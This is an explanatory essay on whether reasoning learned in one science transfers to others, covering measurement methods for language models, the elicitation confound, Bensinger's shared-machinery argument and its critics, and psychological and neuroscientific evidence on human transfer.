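# Cross-domain transfer of reasoning: why a system expert in one science may readily acquire others

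## The claim and the ways to test it

Cross-domain transfer of reasoning is the effect that learning one domain has on performance in another. A domain is a field with its own facts, methods and problems, such as chemistry or number theory. Psychologists study transfer in students and experts, and machine-learning researchers study it in language models. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence because of an argument about how AI might come to do science. The argument is that physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics all draw on shared machinery, meaning mental or computational processes used in more than one domain. Experts in different sciences would then differ mainly in what they had studied. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a version of this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He started from the fact that humans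 can do all these sciences although evolution never selected for any of them.

Suppose a system does chemistry at an expert level. It can plan syntheses, interpret spectra and notice when a reported yield is impossible, and its developers now want it to learn geology. According to the transfer argument, a system that masters one science is close to mastering the rest, so most of the work is already done. On this view, inferring which reactions formed a mineral takes much the same thinking as inferring which reactions formed a residue in a flask, and the system only needs to learn the names of minerals, the ages of strata and the conventions of geological maps. A sceptic would answer that reconstructing a folded rock sequence from a few scattered outcrops takes skills that no chemistry problem exercises, so the system still needs extensive training.

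### Three claims in one

The case of the chemist and the rocks runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The shared-learner claim is that one kind of system can learn many sciences if it gets data on each. If two copies of the same untrained network were trained, one on chemistry and the other on geology, and both became expert, that would support the claim. If that kind of system performed poorly in some science despite ample data, while a system of another design succeeded, that would count against it. The claim does not require that learning chemistry help with geology.

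The shared-skill claim is that training in one science improves performance in another. A test is to train a system on chemistry alone and see whether its geology score rises. A rise supports the claim, though what the system knew beforehand seriously complicates the interpretation. If scores stay flat or fall across many pairs of sciences, despite room to improve, that is evidence against the claim.

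The faster-learning claim is that an expert in one science needs less data or practice to learn another. Suppose a system without chemistry training needs 10,000 geology problems to reach a given score, and a system expert in chemistry needs 4,000. This 60% reduction would support the claim even if the chemistry expert had started out no better at geology than the other system. Equal learning curves would count against the claim, and so would slower learning by the chemistry expert because old habits interfered.

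The supply of data determines how much of this the original argument needs. When every science has plenty of material, developers can train on all of it, so they get most of what they want from the shared-learner claim alone. But only shared skill or faster learning will help in a field that is new or thinly documented.

### Knowledge and reasoning

The argument also assumes that a science divides into knowledge of the field (its facts, notation and techniques) and reasoning, which includes breaking down a problem, forming and checking a hypothesis, and noticing an error. Only the reasoning is supposed to carry over to other sciences.

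In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to hold reasoning fixed while changing the knowledge required. They built 144 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair take the same steps to solve but come from different sciences, and 22 of the pairs match chemistry with earth science. In one pair, the first problem asks for the pressure of two moles of gas at a given temperature and volume, and the second asks for the pH of a weak acid given its concentration and dissociation constant. Both require recalling a formula, putting in the numbers and computing. A model that solves the gas problem but fails the acid problem presumably lacks the chemistry knowledge.

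Abdaljalil and colleagues then compared models that write out extended reasoning before answering with versions or related models that do not. The reasoning version improved on 69 pairs, and on 63 of these (91.3%) it improved on only one of the two problems. They conclude that extended reasoning, at least on problems of three to five steps, mostly helps models recall facts. This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A model can only improve on a problem it previously got wrong, so if the weaker version had already solved the gas problem, better reasoning could show up only on the acid problem and would be misclassified as better knowledge. Chance also produces one-sided gains. Turning on reasoning in one model, Qwen3-32B, corrected 21 answers but made 20 others wrong, which looks much like noise.

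*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) reviews two other methods, each with its own problems. Some researchers write artificial puzzles that need no outside facts, but these puzzles are far removed from science. Others train a classifier to label exam questions as heavy on knowledge or heavy on reasoning, but a label for the question doesn't show what the tested model knows. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) adds that a model may hold the relevant fact and still fail to apply it, and warns against strictly separating knowledge from reasoning.

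The warning applies to the sciences themselves. Geologists know that a fault is younger than the rock layers it cuts, and they use this fact every day as a rule of inference. If much of scientific reasoning consists of rules like this one, the sciences have less reasoning in common.

### How developers train a language model

Most of the evidence on machines comes from language models, neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the network's billions of internal numbers so that it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it has had little or no practice in answering questions as a user would want.

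The model then undergoes further training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate worked examples by raising the probability of each token in a solution written by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones, often from a program that checks the final answer, and the training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

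*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for one family of models, which few developers do. Pretraining took up to 5.9 trillion tokens and included a large collection of academic papers, so a model like this has been trained on a great deal of geology before any later training specializes it in chemistry. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with a higher share of mathematics and code, and it already included written-out reasoning. The remaining stages were training on long documents, supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in that order.

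Researchers measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks that report a score for each subject are useful for studying transfer. *SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P, has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level subfields. It reports separate scores for chemistry and geology, and for subfields such as geochemistry and structural geology.

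### Measuring transfer

Transfer from domain A to domain B is the change in the score on B that training on A causes:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (base model's score on B)

It can be positive, zero or negative. Negative transfer that destroys an ability the model used to have goes by the name of forgetting. A gain of six points is hard to judge alone, though, because some subjects are easier to improve than others. The transfer ratio therefore compares it with what direct training achieves:

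transfer ratio = (gain on B from training on A) ÷ (gain on B from training on B)

Suppose a base model scores 40% in geology. One copy scores 46% after training on chemistry, and another scores 52% after training on geology. The transfer is 6 points and the direct gain is 12, so the ratio is 6/12 = 0.5. This means chemistry training raised the geology score half as much as geology training did. If the chemistry-trained copy had dropped to 37%, the ratio would have been −3/12 = −0.25.

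The comparison is fair only if both copies receive the same amount and kind of training. The ratio can also differ with the direction of transfer. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for one small model that give a ratio of about 0.33 from mathematics to science and 0.81 from science to mathematics.

A ratio can be misleadingly large when its denominator is small, so it is best read alongside the scores behind it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a ratio called the Transferability Index, which divides the relative gain on other subjects by the relative gain in mathematics, the subject trained on. It measures how much an improvement in mathematics carries over to other subjects, whereas the transfer ratio measures how well one kind of training substitutes for another. One of their models has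 an index of 741.5% on other reasoning tasks, even though it got worse on two of the four tests in that group. The index was so high because the model's gain in mathematics, the denominator, was modest and its score on a single planning test rose from 10.7% to 69.3%.

### The elicitation confound

The main difficulty with all such measurements is that a model pretrained on nearly all published text has already learned material from every science. If chemistry training raises its geology score, the training may have built a skill that geology also needs, or it may only have led the model to use geology it learned in pretraining, for instance by teaching it to work in steps or to state its answer in a form the marking program can read. The second effect is called elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already had rather than teaching it a new one.

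Formatting alone can greatly affect a model's score. Yang and colleagues' base model initially scored roughly 10% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable, and that part of any later gain came from fixing this. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* that a base model's low score does not show that it lacks the knowledge.

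In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) improved the reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model without further training. They fixed the first two tokens of its responses as a full stop with two line breaks, then the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The cue worked because "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples used in midtraining. When Wang and colleagues ran a shorter version of midtraining with "chicken" in place of "okay", "Chicken" became a cue for reasoning, and accuracy with that opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Reinforcement learning had made the "Okay" opening much more common. Training on almost any subject could plausibly do the same, and performance in every other subject would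 then appear to benefit.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show why such gains can be large. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of that training gives each response y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability for the response, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Let a base model find the correct answer 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let β be 0.2. Training multiplies the weight of the correct answer by e⁵, about 148, and its probability becomes 60%. The score has leapt, yet the model produces nothing that it could not produce before. Li and Liu reserve the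 term "capability creation" for training that enlarges the set of things a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts.

One way to look for the difference is to give the base model many attempts and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies this measure to 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. That is good evidence of elicitation for those problems, though longer training in the same study also seemed to add modest reasoning ability. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because 64 blind guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one. Even on open questions, the result depends on the settings for sampling answers, which is why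 Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) advise caution with it in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*.

A better control is to test the model on material it cannot have seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which random rewards raised a model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest of the text for more than half of the test. Memorised questions may therefore explain the gain from random rewards, but researchers still dispute the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated calculation problems.

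None of this proves that all gains are elicitation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can join simple steps into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Cheng and colleagues saw trained models go beyond their base models on a logic puzzle that pretraining text probably rarely covers. The question is still open, and the answer may well differ by subject.

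Elicitation affects the three claims differently. It does not weaken the shared-learner claim, which does not depend on where the ability in geology came from. Elicitation is also enough for a developer who only wants today's chemistry model to answer geology questions. But a gain on B supports the shared-skill claim only after some control has made elicitation unlikely. The faster-learning claim has the same problem, because a model that seems to learn geology quickly may be recovering what it had already read in pretraining. Pretraining can also hide transfer. If it has brought the geology score close to its ceiling, training on chemistry can add little, and a measured transfer of zero is very weak evidence.

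Studies of people can show whether human expertise carries over from one subject to another. Controlled experiments can show whether training on one subject changes the score on another, and learning theory can show when it should. Examining networks can show whether the same parts serve both subjects. Test scores can show whether abilities go together, but not why. Fields missing from the training data can be used to test whether an expert system can learn what it has not already read. The record of AI in research can show how far the competence of actual systems extends.

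## The argument from shared machinery, and the comparison with airplanes and scissors

Bensinger made the argument while explaining why he expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, but someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept what he says about the sciences. He set it out in his post for MIRI in April 2023, and returned to it a month later in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly an AI system with the breadth of human intellect. In numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

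1. Human brains can do astrophysics, category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) and the other hard sciences.
2. Evolution never selected human brains for ability in any of them.
3. So one set of abilities, which evolved for other problems, made all the sciences possible at once.
4. An AI system that can do all the work humans do in one hard science will very probably have a comparable set of abilities.
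5. What this system still lacks in the other sciences is therefore mainly knowledge.

Step 4 rests on a prediction about what people will build first. Bensinger suspects that a narrow system could in principle match human chemists at all their scientific work and still lack what the other sciences require. But he "very strongly" expects people to build general reasoners that can do the job before they work out how to build narrow systems that can.

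The prediction applies only to a system that can do "all the work". AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does one task within biology, so its narrowness doesn't count against the prediction. In a reply to a reader, Bensinger said the system would be at least as productive as a scientist who makes varied and original contributions, and could design experiments, operate equipment and apply theories to real phenomena. This high standard makes the prediction more plausible but less useful. Working chemists already rely on quantum mechanics, statistics and programming, so a system that could do their whole job would already have learned a good deal of physics and mathematics.

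Bensinger also concedes that human brains "aren't perfectly general", and that a system with the right abilities might be bad at physics because, like many clever people, it hasn't studied the subject. So a chemistry system could fail a geology exam badly without refuting him. The failure would count against his argument only if it continued after the system had the textbooks, the data and reasonable practice. Of the three claims, then, his argument depends most on the faster-learning claim, though he doesn't say how much faster the learning should be. A human chemist who retrains as a geologist has all the abilities in question and still needs years, so a system that lacks only knowledge could still be far from expert.

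### One set of abilities or many

The sciences are too recent for natural selection to have adapted brains to them, so nobody has an inborn faculty for chemistry. In the comments under his second post, Bensinger adds a genetic reason to think scientists share the same basic mental mechanisms. Top scientists belong to the same species as everyone else, and within a generation a mutation can remove a complicated mechanism from some people but can't add one. So a physicist is not born with a complicated mechanism that a chemist lacks.

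This is a good argument about what people are born with, but it leaves open what ten years of training adds. Two children with the same inborn capacity for language can grow up speaking Finnish and Tamil and be unable to understand each other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. In his article *general intelligence*, he notes that chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA and have brains a third the size of ours, yet people seem far better at learning new domains. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that some set of factors in human brains adds up to one central capability for learning. The small difference between the species makes it unlikely that evolution added a separate faculty for each domain. But there could still have been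 several changes, because 5% of a genome of three billion letters is 150 million letters, which leaves room for many small improvements.

A brain with no special faculty for any science might still use different parts for different sciences. Perhaps astronomers depend on a spatial imagination that evolved for navigation, and algebraists on the capacity for grammar. Each science would then draw on its own mix of old abilities, and practice in one might not help much in another. The evolutionary facts fit this account about as well as they fit a single common ability. They are also consistent with the view that writing, teaching and accumulated culture explain much of what humans achieve in science.

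*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent, internally specialized processes, arranged in five levels from code up to deliberation, rather than as one simple faculty. The number of processes hardly weakens the transfer argument if every science needs nearly all of them, but the argument loses most of its force if each science needs only a few, and different ones.

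The observation that humans can do all the sciences also reflects a selection effect. A subject in which no human could make progress would never have become a science, so human abilities were bound to cover the list. The length and variety of the list still need explaining. The variety is good evidence for the shared-learner claim in humans, since one kind of brain has learned all the sciences, but it doesn't show that learning one science helps with learning the next.

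Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, further defend the idea of general intelligence in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, points out that nature is not divided like the buildings on a university campus, and that physicists, psychologists and cell biologists all study one world with one set of laws. But studying one world can still require many methods. A geologist working out the order in which rock layers folded doesn't use the laws of particle physics, even though every grain in the rock obeys them.

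Another page, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, answers that it does, but with "substantial overlap". It gives the example of two sisters, one better at a single thing and the other better at two thousand, and it seems silly to call them equals. This is a fair reply to people who think intelligence can't be compared at all, but it doesn't show that skills overlap, because the second sister may have learned each of hers separately.

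### From human scientists to machines

One of Bensinger's two reasons for expecting general machines before narrow ones is that evolution produced general intelligence early, before humans had much technology. This suggests that general reasoners are comparatively easy to find. But evolution never rewarded any animal for chemistry, so a narrow chemist had no chance to evolve, whereas developers can reward a network millions of times for chemistry and nothing else. We can therefore infer little from the history of brains about which kind comes first when people try to build the narrow one.

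Bensinger's other reason, given in a footnote to the MIRI post, is that scientific problems vary so much that the habits directing a scientist's attention must be very general. The physical world is too complex to simulate in full, so a scientist has to choose a level of detail, decide which features matter at that level and disregard nearly everything else. By contrast, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, only has to consider sequences of board positions, and many of its rules of thumb about what to ignore can be specific to Go.

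Suppose a reaction gives half the expected yield. The solvent may have been wet, the thermometer faulty, the bottle mislabelled or the theory wrong, and no textbook rule settles which to check first. Choosing well looks like general good judgement, which is the most persuasive part of the argument. Exam questions leave out most of this work, which is why Bensinger talks about whole jobs. But a chemist's good judgement may consist largely of remembered cases of wet solvents and faulty thermometers. If so, to learn geology the chemistry system would need a geologist's years of cases as well as the textbooks.

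The familiar comparison between airplanes and birds gives another reason to doubt that conclusions about people apply to machines. A discussion of language models on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, includes the usual point that an artificial system can equal or exceed a natural one while working differently. An airplane flies without flapping its wings. A machine might likewise do expert chemistry without whatever lets humans do it, and then the breadth of human ability would be a poor guide to the breadth of the machine's.

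Whether narrow or general systems arrive first won't settle the question either. A language model that can do all of chemistry and also geology may have learned geology directly from its pretraining data, rather than through chemistry. Narrow systems may also arrive late because few people try to build them.

### Airplanes and scissors

According to the transfer argument, physics and chemistry are more like two jobs for a single machine, which can do either one once it has the right information, than like an airplane and a pair of scissors. Airplanes and scissors work by different mechanisms, so someone who has built a perfect airplane is no closer to being able to cut paper.

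Some abilities of AI systems are like separate tools. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play checkers, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the same supplement. Getting better at chess would not have brought it any closer to playing another game. Two sciences would be separate in this way if an expert in one needed as much training in the other as a complete beginner, and if nothing that made it good at the first helped it do the second.

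The comparison leaves out how the tools are made. One well-equipped workshop can produce both an airplane and a pair of scissors. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo went on to break previous records in chess, and that the algorithm also did very well at Atari video games. But its developers trained a separate network for chess, and the network that had mastered Go couldn't play it. Here the learning algorithm is the workshop, and the trained networks are the tools. The shared-learner claim can therefore be true of a system whose abilities are as unrelated as an airplane and a pair of scissors, so showing that one kind of network can learn every science does not refute the sceptic.

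Many pairs of sciences probably fall somewhere in between. An electric drill can also drive screws or sand wood with a different attachment, so its owner already has most of the machine needed for those jobs.

Suppose a research project has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. An expert system from another science already has the skills for 16 of them and gets each right 99% of the time. The other four depend on skills peculiar to the new field, and there it succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the project is

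0.99¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.05

The system already has the skills for 16 of the 20 steps, yet it fails 19 projects out of 20. If further training brings the four weak steps up to 99% as well, its chance of completing a project rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

So a system can be nearly useless in a new science and still have most of the required skills. Poor early results in geology wouldn't refute the transfer argument, though a large overlap in skills isn't enough to make the system a geologist. The argument's practical value depends on how long the remaining four steps take to learn. If a week with the right data is enough, Bensinger is right in every way that matters to a developer. If they take years of fieldwork that nobody has recorded, the 16 shared steps save much less than 80% of the work.

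How readily expertise transfers may also differ from one pair of sciences to another, so a single comparison may not fit them all. Physics and chemistry share equations, instruments and even some problems, while pure mathematics and field geology share much less. An expert in physics could easily have most of what chemistry requires, while an expert in number theory has very little of what geology requires.

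In an exchange on Scott Aaronson's blog, one sceptic compares "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, superhuman strength, X-ray vision and so on, but defining it doesn't make it physically possible. The same might be true of an ability to do every science, if "science" is merely a name for a list of unrelated feats. This is hard to believe because, although nobody has ever had X-ray vision, John von Neumann did important work in pure mathematics, quantum mechanics, economics and computing. His career shows that one brain can do both mathematics and economics, though not that the mathematics helped with the economics.

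### What counts as machinery

In his second post, Bensinger defines the kind of AI he worries about as having the "basic mental machinery" for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. He admits in a footnote that the phrase is vague. When a reader asked what this machinery was, he replied that he didn't know. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, lacked some of it, but he based this only on an overall impression of how its output differed from top scientists' work.

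He did offer a way to recognise the machinery by its results. He thinks a million chimpanzees would fail to build a superintelligence even with billions of years, unless their minds evolved in the meantime, whereas top human scientists would succeed given enough time. This test separates humans from chimpanzees but doesn't show what makes them different, so we can't use it to determine whether a system trained only on chemistry would have the machinery.

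This vagueness is a problem because the transfer argument needs a chemistry expert to have gained something from chemistry that an untrained network lacks and that is useful in geology. Bensinger suggests that von Neumann as a small child would have lacked some of the machinery for science but had "meta-machinery" that would develop into it through normal growth and learning. He grants that there may be no sharp line between the two. But if the capacity to develop the machinery counts as having it, then an untrained network that could learn chemistry from scratch has it too. Saying that a chemistry expert "has the machinery for geology" would then mean only that it could learn geology somehow, which is the shared-learner claim.

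Bensinger's footnote suggests a definition that avoids the word: AI that matches smart humans across all the scientific work of one hard science. He then expects, "as a strong default", that such a system could generalize to the rest. This version is better because someone could test it by giving the system a second science and measuring how much training it takes. But the definition no longer explains why the ability would spread. Shared machinery was the reason to expect that, and without an account of it the expectation rests on the human precedent.

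Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their supplement that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't quantify the range of environments and challenges that a definition would include. They suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn instead of how much it knows. This is sound advice for testing transfer, because a developer can get a high score in almost any domain with enough training data.

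They illustrate the point with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere in town and avoid rush-hour traffic. They conclude that some learning produces "mental gears" that people can reuse in many situations.

The story is convincing for a single town, but different sciences are more like different towns, and Beth's map of the first shows none of the streets in the second. Her skill at reading maps will save her a great deal of time if somebody has already mapped the second town. In a young science nobody has drawn the map yet, so she would need to know how to survey.

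Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, would discard the concept of general intelligence. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), Vallor compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. In Vallor's view, both are outdated concepts that refer to nothing real, and a richer scientific vocabulary can improve on them.

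Vallor may be right about the concept of general intelligence, but the transfer argument could hold without it. Chemists who believed in phlogiston were wrong that it existed but right that burning, rusting and breathing have something in common, which turned out to be reactions with oxygen. Similarly, researchers can test whether chemistry training shortens geology training without believing in a substance called general intelligence.

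### Many specialists in place of one generalist

Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that AI could become broadly capable as a large collection of specialised services, with no single general system at the centre. In chemistry, one service might search the literature, another plan syntheses and a third interpret spectra. Together they could do all the work of a chemist, although none could do anything beyond its own task. Extending the collection to geology would mean building more services. This challenges step 4, because the work gets done without any system that has general abilities.

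A defender of Bensinger can reply that something must still decide which question to pursue, which service to call and how to interpret conflicting results. Bensinger thinks this ability to direct attention has to be general. Human scientists could make these decisions, but then the machines would not be doing all of the science.

The services model also makes it easier to see how much machinery two sciences share. Literature search and statistical analysis would serve geologists almost unchanged, while synthesis planning would be of little use to them. The owners of the chemistry collection could count the new services they had to build for geology. The collection would be general in the way a workshop is if they had automated the building of services and could produce one for geology as readily as one for chemistry.

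Others deny that humans are general, which would remove the argument's precedent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the blogger Natnael Getahun responds to a 2026 paper that takes this view. According to the paper, humans are good at the tasks that matter to their existence and seem general to themselves only because they can't see their blind spots. It predicts that AI will specialise too, because models that are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate in the domains that matter will lose out to models better suited to those domains. Getahun disagrees that developers should therefore aim for specialised systems.

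The point about blind spots weakens the transfer argument less than it may seem to, because the argument only needs the sciences to fall within the range of things humans can learn. Bensinger grants that brains are not perfectly general, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that people can't match the best chess programs unaided. Astrophysics is hard for the opposing view to explain, because understanding the inside of a star never helped anyone's ancestors survive. The abilities humans developed extended far beyond whatever they had specialised in.

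The economic point may well be correct, but it concerns which systems people will choose to use. A hospital hires a cardiologist to treat hearts and a neurologist to treat brains, and would be foolish to look for one person who excels at both. Yet the two spent years in the same medical training before they specialised. The narrow AI systems on a market could likewise share much of their training, especially if developers build them all from the same base model.

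A reader of the MIRI post raised the related objection that neural networks have no "secret sauce" that unlocks everything else once found, and that their abilities grow gradually with scale and other inputs. This is a serious objection to Bensinger's belief that AI will overtake human scientists very soon after reaching their level. It matters less for transfer between sciences, because an ability that several sciences share could also improve gradually, and the system would then get better at all of them together.

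The range of tasks AI systems already do well bears on this question, but writers disagree about how much it shows. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a group of authors who think the evidence for general intelligence is already strong. They note that current models perform comparably to human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* is more cautious, arguing that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities, and that obvious blunders don't by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence.

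The caution is justified, because breadth is weaker evidence of general reasoning in a language model than in a person. When a chemist gives a sensible answer about an unfamiliar rock formation, we infer that the chemist reasons well in general, since we know that chemists tend to read little geology. We can't infer the same from a language model's answer, because its pretraining already covered geology.

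## What human minds show about transfer between fields

Human scientists are the only precedent for the transfer argument. In more than a century of research, psychologists have found strong evidence that the same abilities serve many subjects, but much weaker evidence that practice in one subject helps with others.

### Why people's test scores go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone who scores above average in verbal reasoning, for example, will probably score above average in numerical reasoning too. This is one of the most replicated findings in psychology, according to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*. Charles Spearman, who first described the pattern, attributed it to a single general ability that every test draws on. Psychologists call the factor that the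 tests share g, and they can compute each person's score on it.

The correlations between tests that give rise to g don't require a single shared ability. According to sampling theory, each test draws on many small, independent processes, and different tests share some of them. If a mind has 100 equally important processes and each test uses 50 of them at random, two tests share 25 on average, and their scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, even though no process is used in every test.

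Abilities might also help each other grow, which psychologists call mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at solving visual patterns, and those who started out better at the patterns gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this result, unlike a single g. The transfer argument needs growth in one ability to help another, as mutualism claims. But nobody in the study received special training in either ability, so something else, such as a good school, could have sped up both.

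All three explanations may be partly true, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out, and a century of research has produced no consensus on where g comes from. The factor describes differences between people and does not show how any one mind is built. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, but tuning the engine does nothing for the brakes. The same caution applies to common factors in the scores of AI models.

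### Brain regions that respond to many hard tasks

Brain imaging gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. The "multiple-demand" network is a set of regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active as almost any task gets harder. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) mapped it in 449 people who did three kinds of task in a scanner. In one, they watched a series of pictures and noted when one matched the picture two places earlier. In another, they worked out whether two objects differed in shape or texture, and whether a second pair differed in the same way. In the third, they solved spoken addition and subtraction problems.

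Assem and colleagues compared arithmetic with listening to stories, and each of the other two tasks with a less demanding one. Ten regions in each hemisphere stood out in all three comparisons and were strongly connected with each other, with another 17 areas around them. The regions responded more strongly to some tasks than to others, but the differences were modest.

A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so studying people with brain damage is a better test of whether the region is needed. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, recruited 247 patients with damage confined to one side of the brain. Patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people at both analogies and logical deductions. A statistical analysis of the injuries linked both kinds of reasoning to a single network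 in the right frontal lobe. The same network was implicated in Raven's matrices, a standard test of solving unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that different kinds of reasoning depend on some of the same tissue, though the network is narrower than the one Assem and colleagues saw.

Some reasoning seems to rely on other parts of the brain. According to *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, reasoning about tools and physical objects involves an area in the left hemisphere that showed no activity during an abstract reasoning task. In an earlier experiment with 245 people, skill at this physical reasoning was largely unrelated to skill at abstract reasoning. A chemist at the bench or a geologist in the field presumably needs both. The same brain region may also handle two tasks differently. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent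 coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that multiple-demand regions represent rules about sounds differently from rules about sights.

The imaging supports the view that people use many of the same brain systems in every science. But students have a multiple-demand network before they study any chemistry, so the scans don't show whether studying chemistry helps with geology.

### How far practice carries

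Plato thought that arithmetic made even dull students quicker at other things, as the psychologist Richard Nisbett recalls in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*. European schools later taught Latin and Greek partly because of the same theory, known as formal discipline. Thorndike and Woodworth tested it in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901).

In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes. They next practised on rectangles for one to two thousand trials, checking the true area after each guess. They then retook the original test without feedback. Five of the six improved on rectangles of the shape they had practised. On triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size, four improved and two got worse.

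One participant, "Be.", accounts for the entire average gain on the unpractised shapes. Be.'s average error on them fell from 28 to 5.2 square centimetres. The other five averaged an error of 15.7 both before and after the training, although their error on the practised rectangles fell from 12.5 to 7.3. During practice, Be. had learned to correct for a constant error, which worked for any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks have "identical elements", such as this habit.

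Thorndike and Woodworth got similar results with reading tasks. After about 250 minutes of marking the verbs in English texts, one person did the job 30% faster with half as many errors. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the work took almost as long as before training, and the errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that their experiments were rough, and with so few participants the individual numbers deserve little trust. More importantly, they noted that they had measured only how well people did on a second task. Training might still have helped people improve at that task faster, so the experiments did not test the faster-learning claim.

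Expertise built up over decades can be just as specific. In experiments that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, a chess master looked at a position from a real game for about five seconds and then reconstructed most of it from memory, while a beginner could place only a few pieces. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. Years of play had taught him to recognise common groups of pieces, which a random board rarely contains, but had not given him an exceptional memory in general. If a chemist's skill at reading spectra works in the same way, it will be of little use for interpreting a rock outcrop.

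Hundreds of experiments have since tested whether memory exercises, video games, music or chess improve thinking in general. Psychologists call an improvement on similar tasks near transfer and an improvement on very different ones far transfer. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. It measured gains relative to a control group in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.30 would take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

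| Training and outcome | All studies | Demanding control activity, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Memory training, effect on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Memory training, effect on reasoning, language and other abilities | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, effect on reasoning, language and other abilities | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The right-hand column includes only studies in which the control group also did something mentally demanding, so that both groups had reason to expect an improvement. It also adjusts for journals' tendency to publish successes. Chess lessons raised children's scores by 0.13 across nine samples, but by only 0.05 in the three samples with such a control group.

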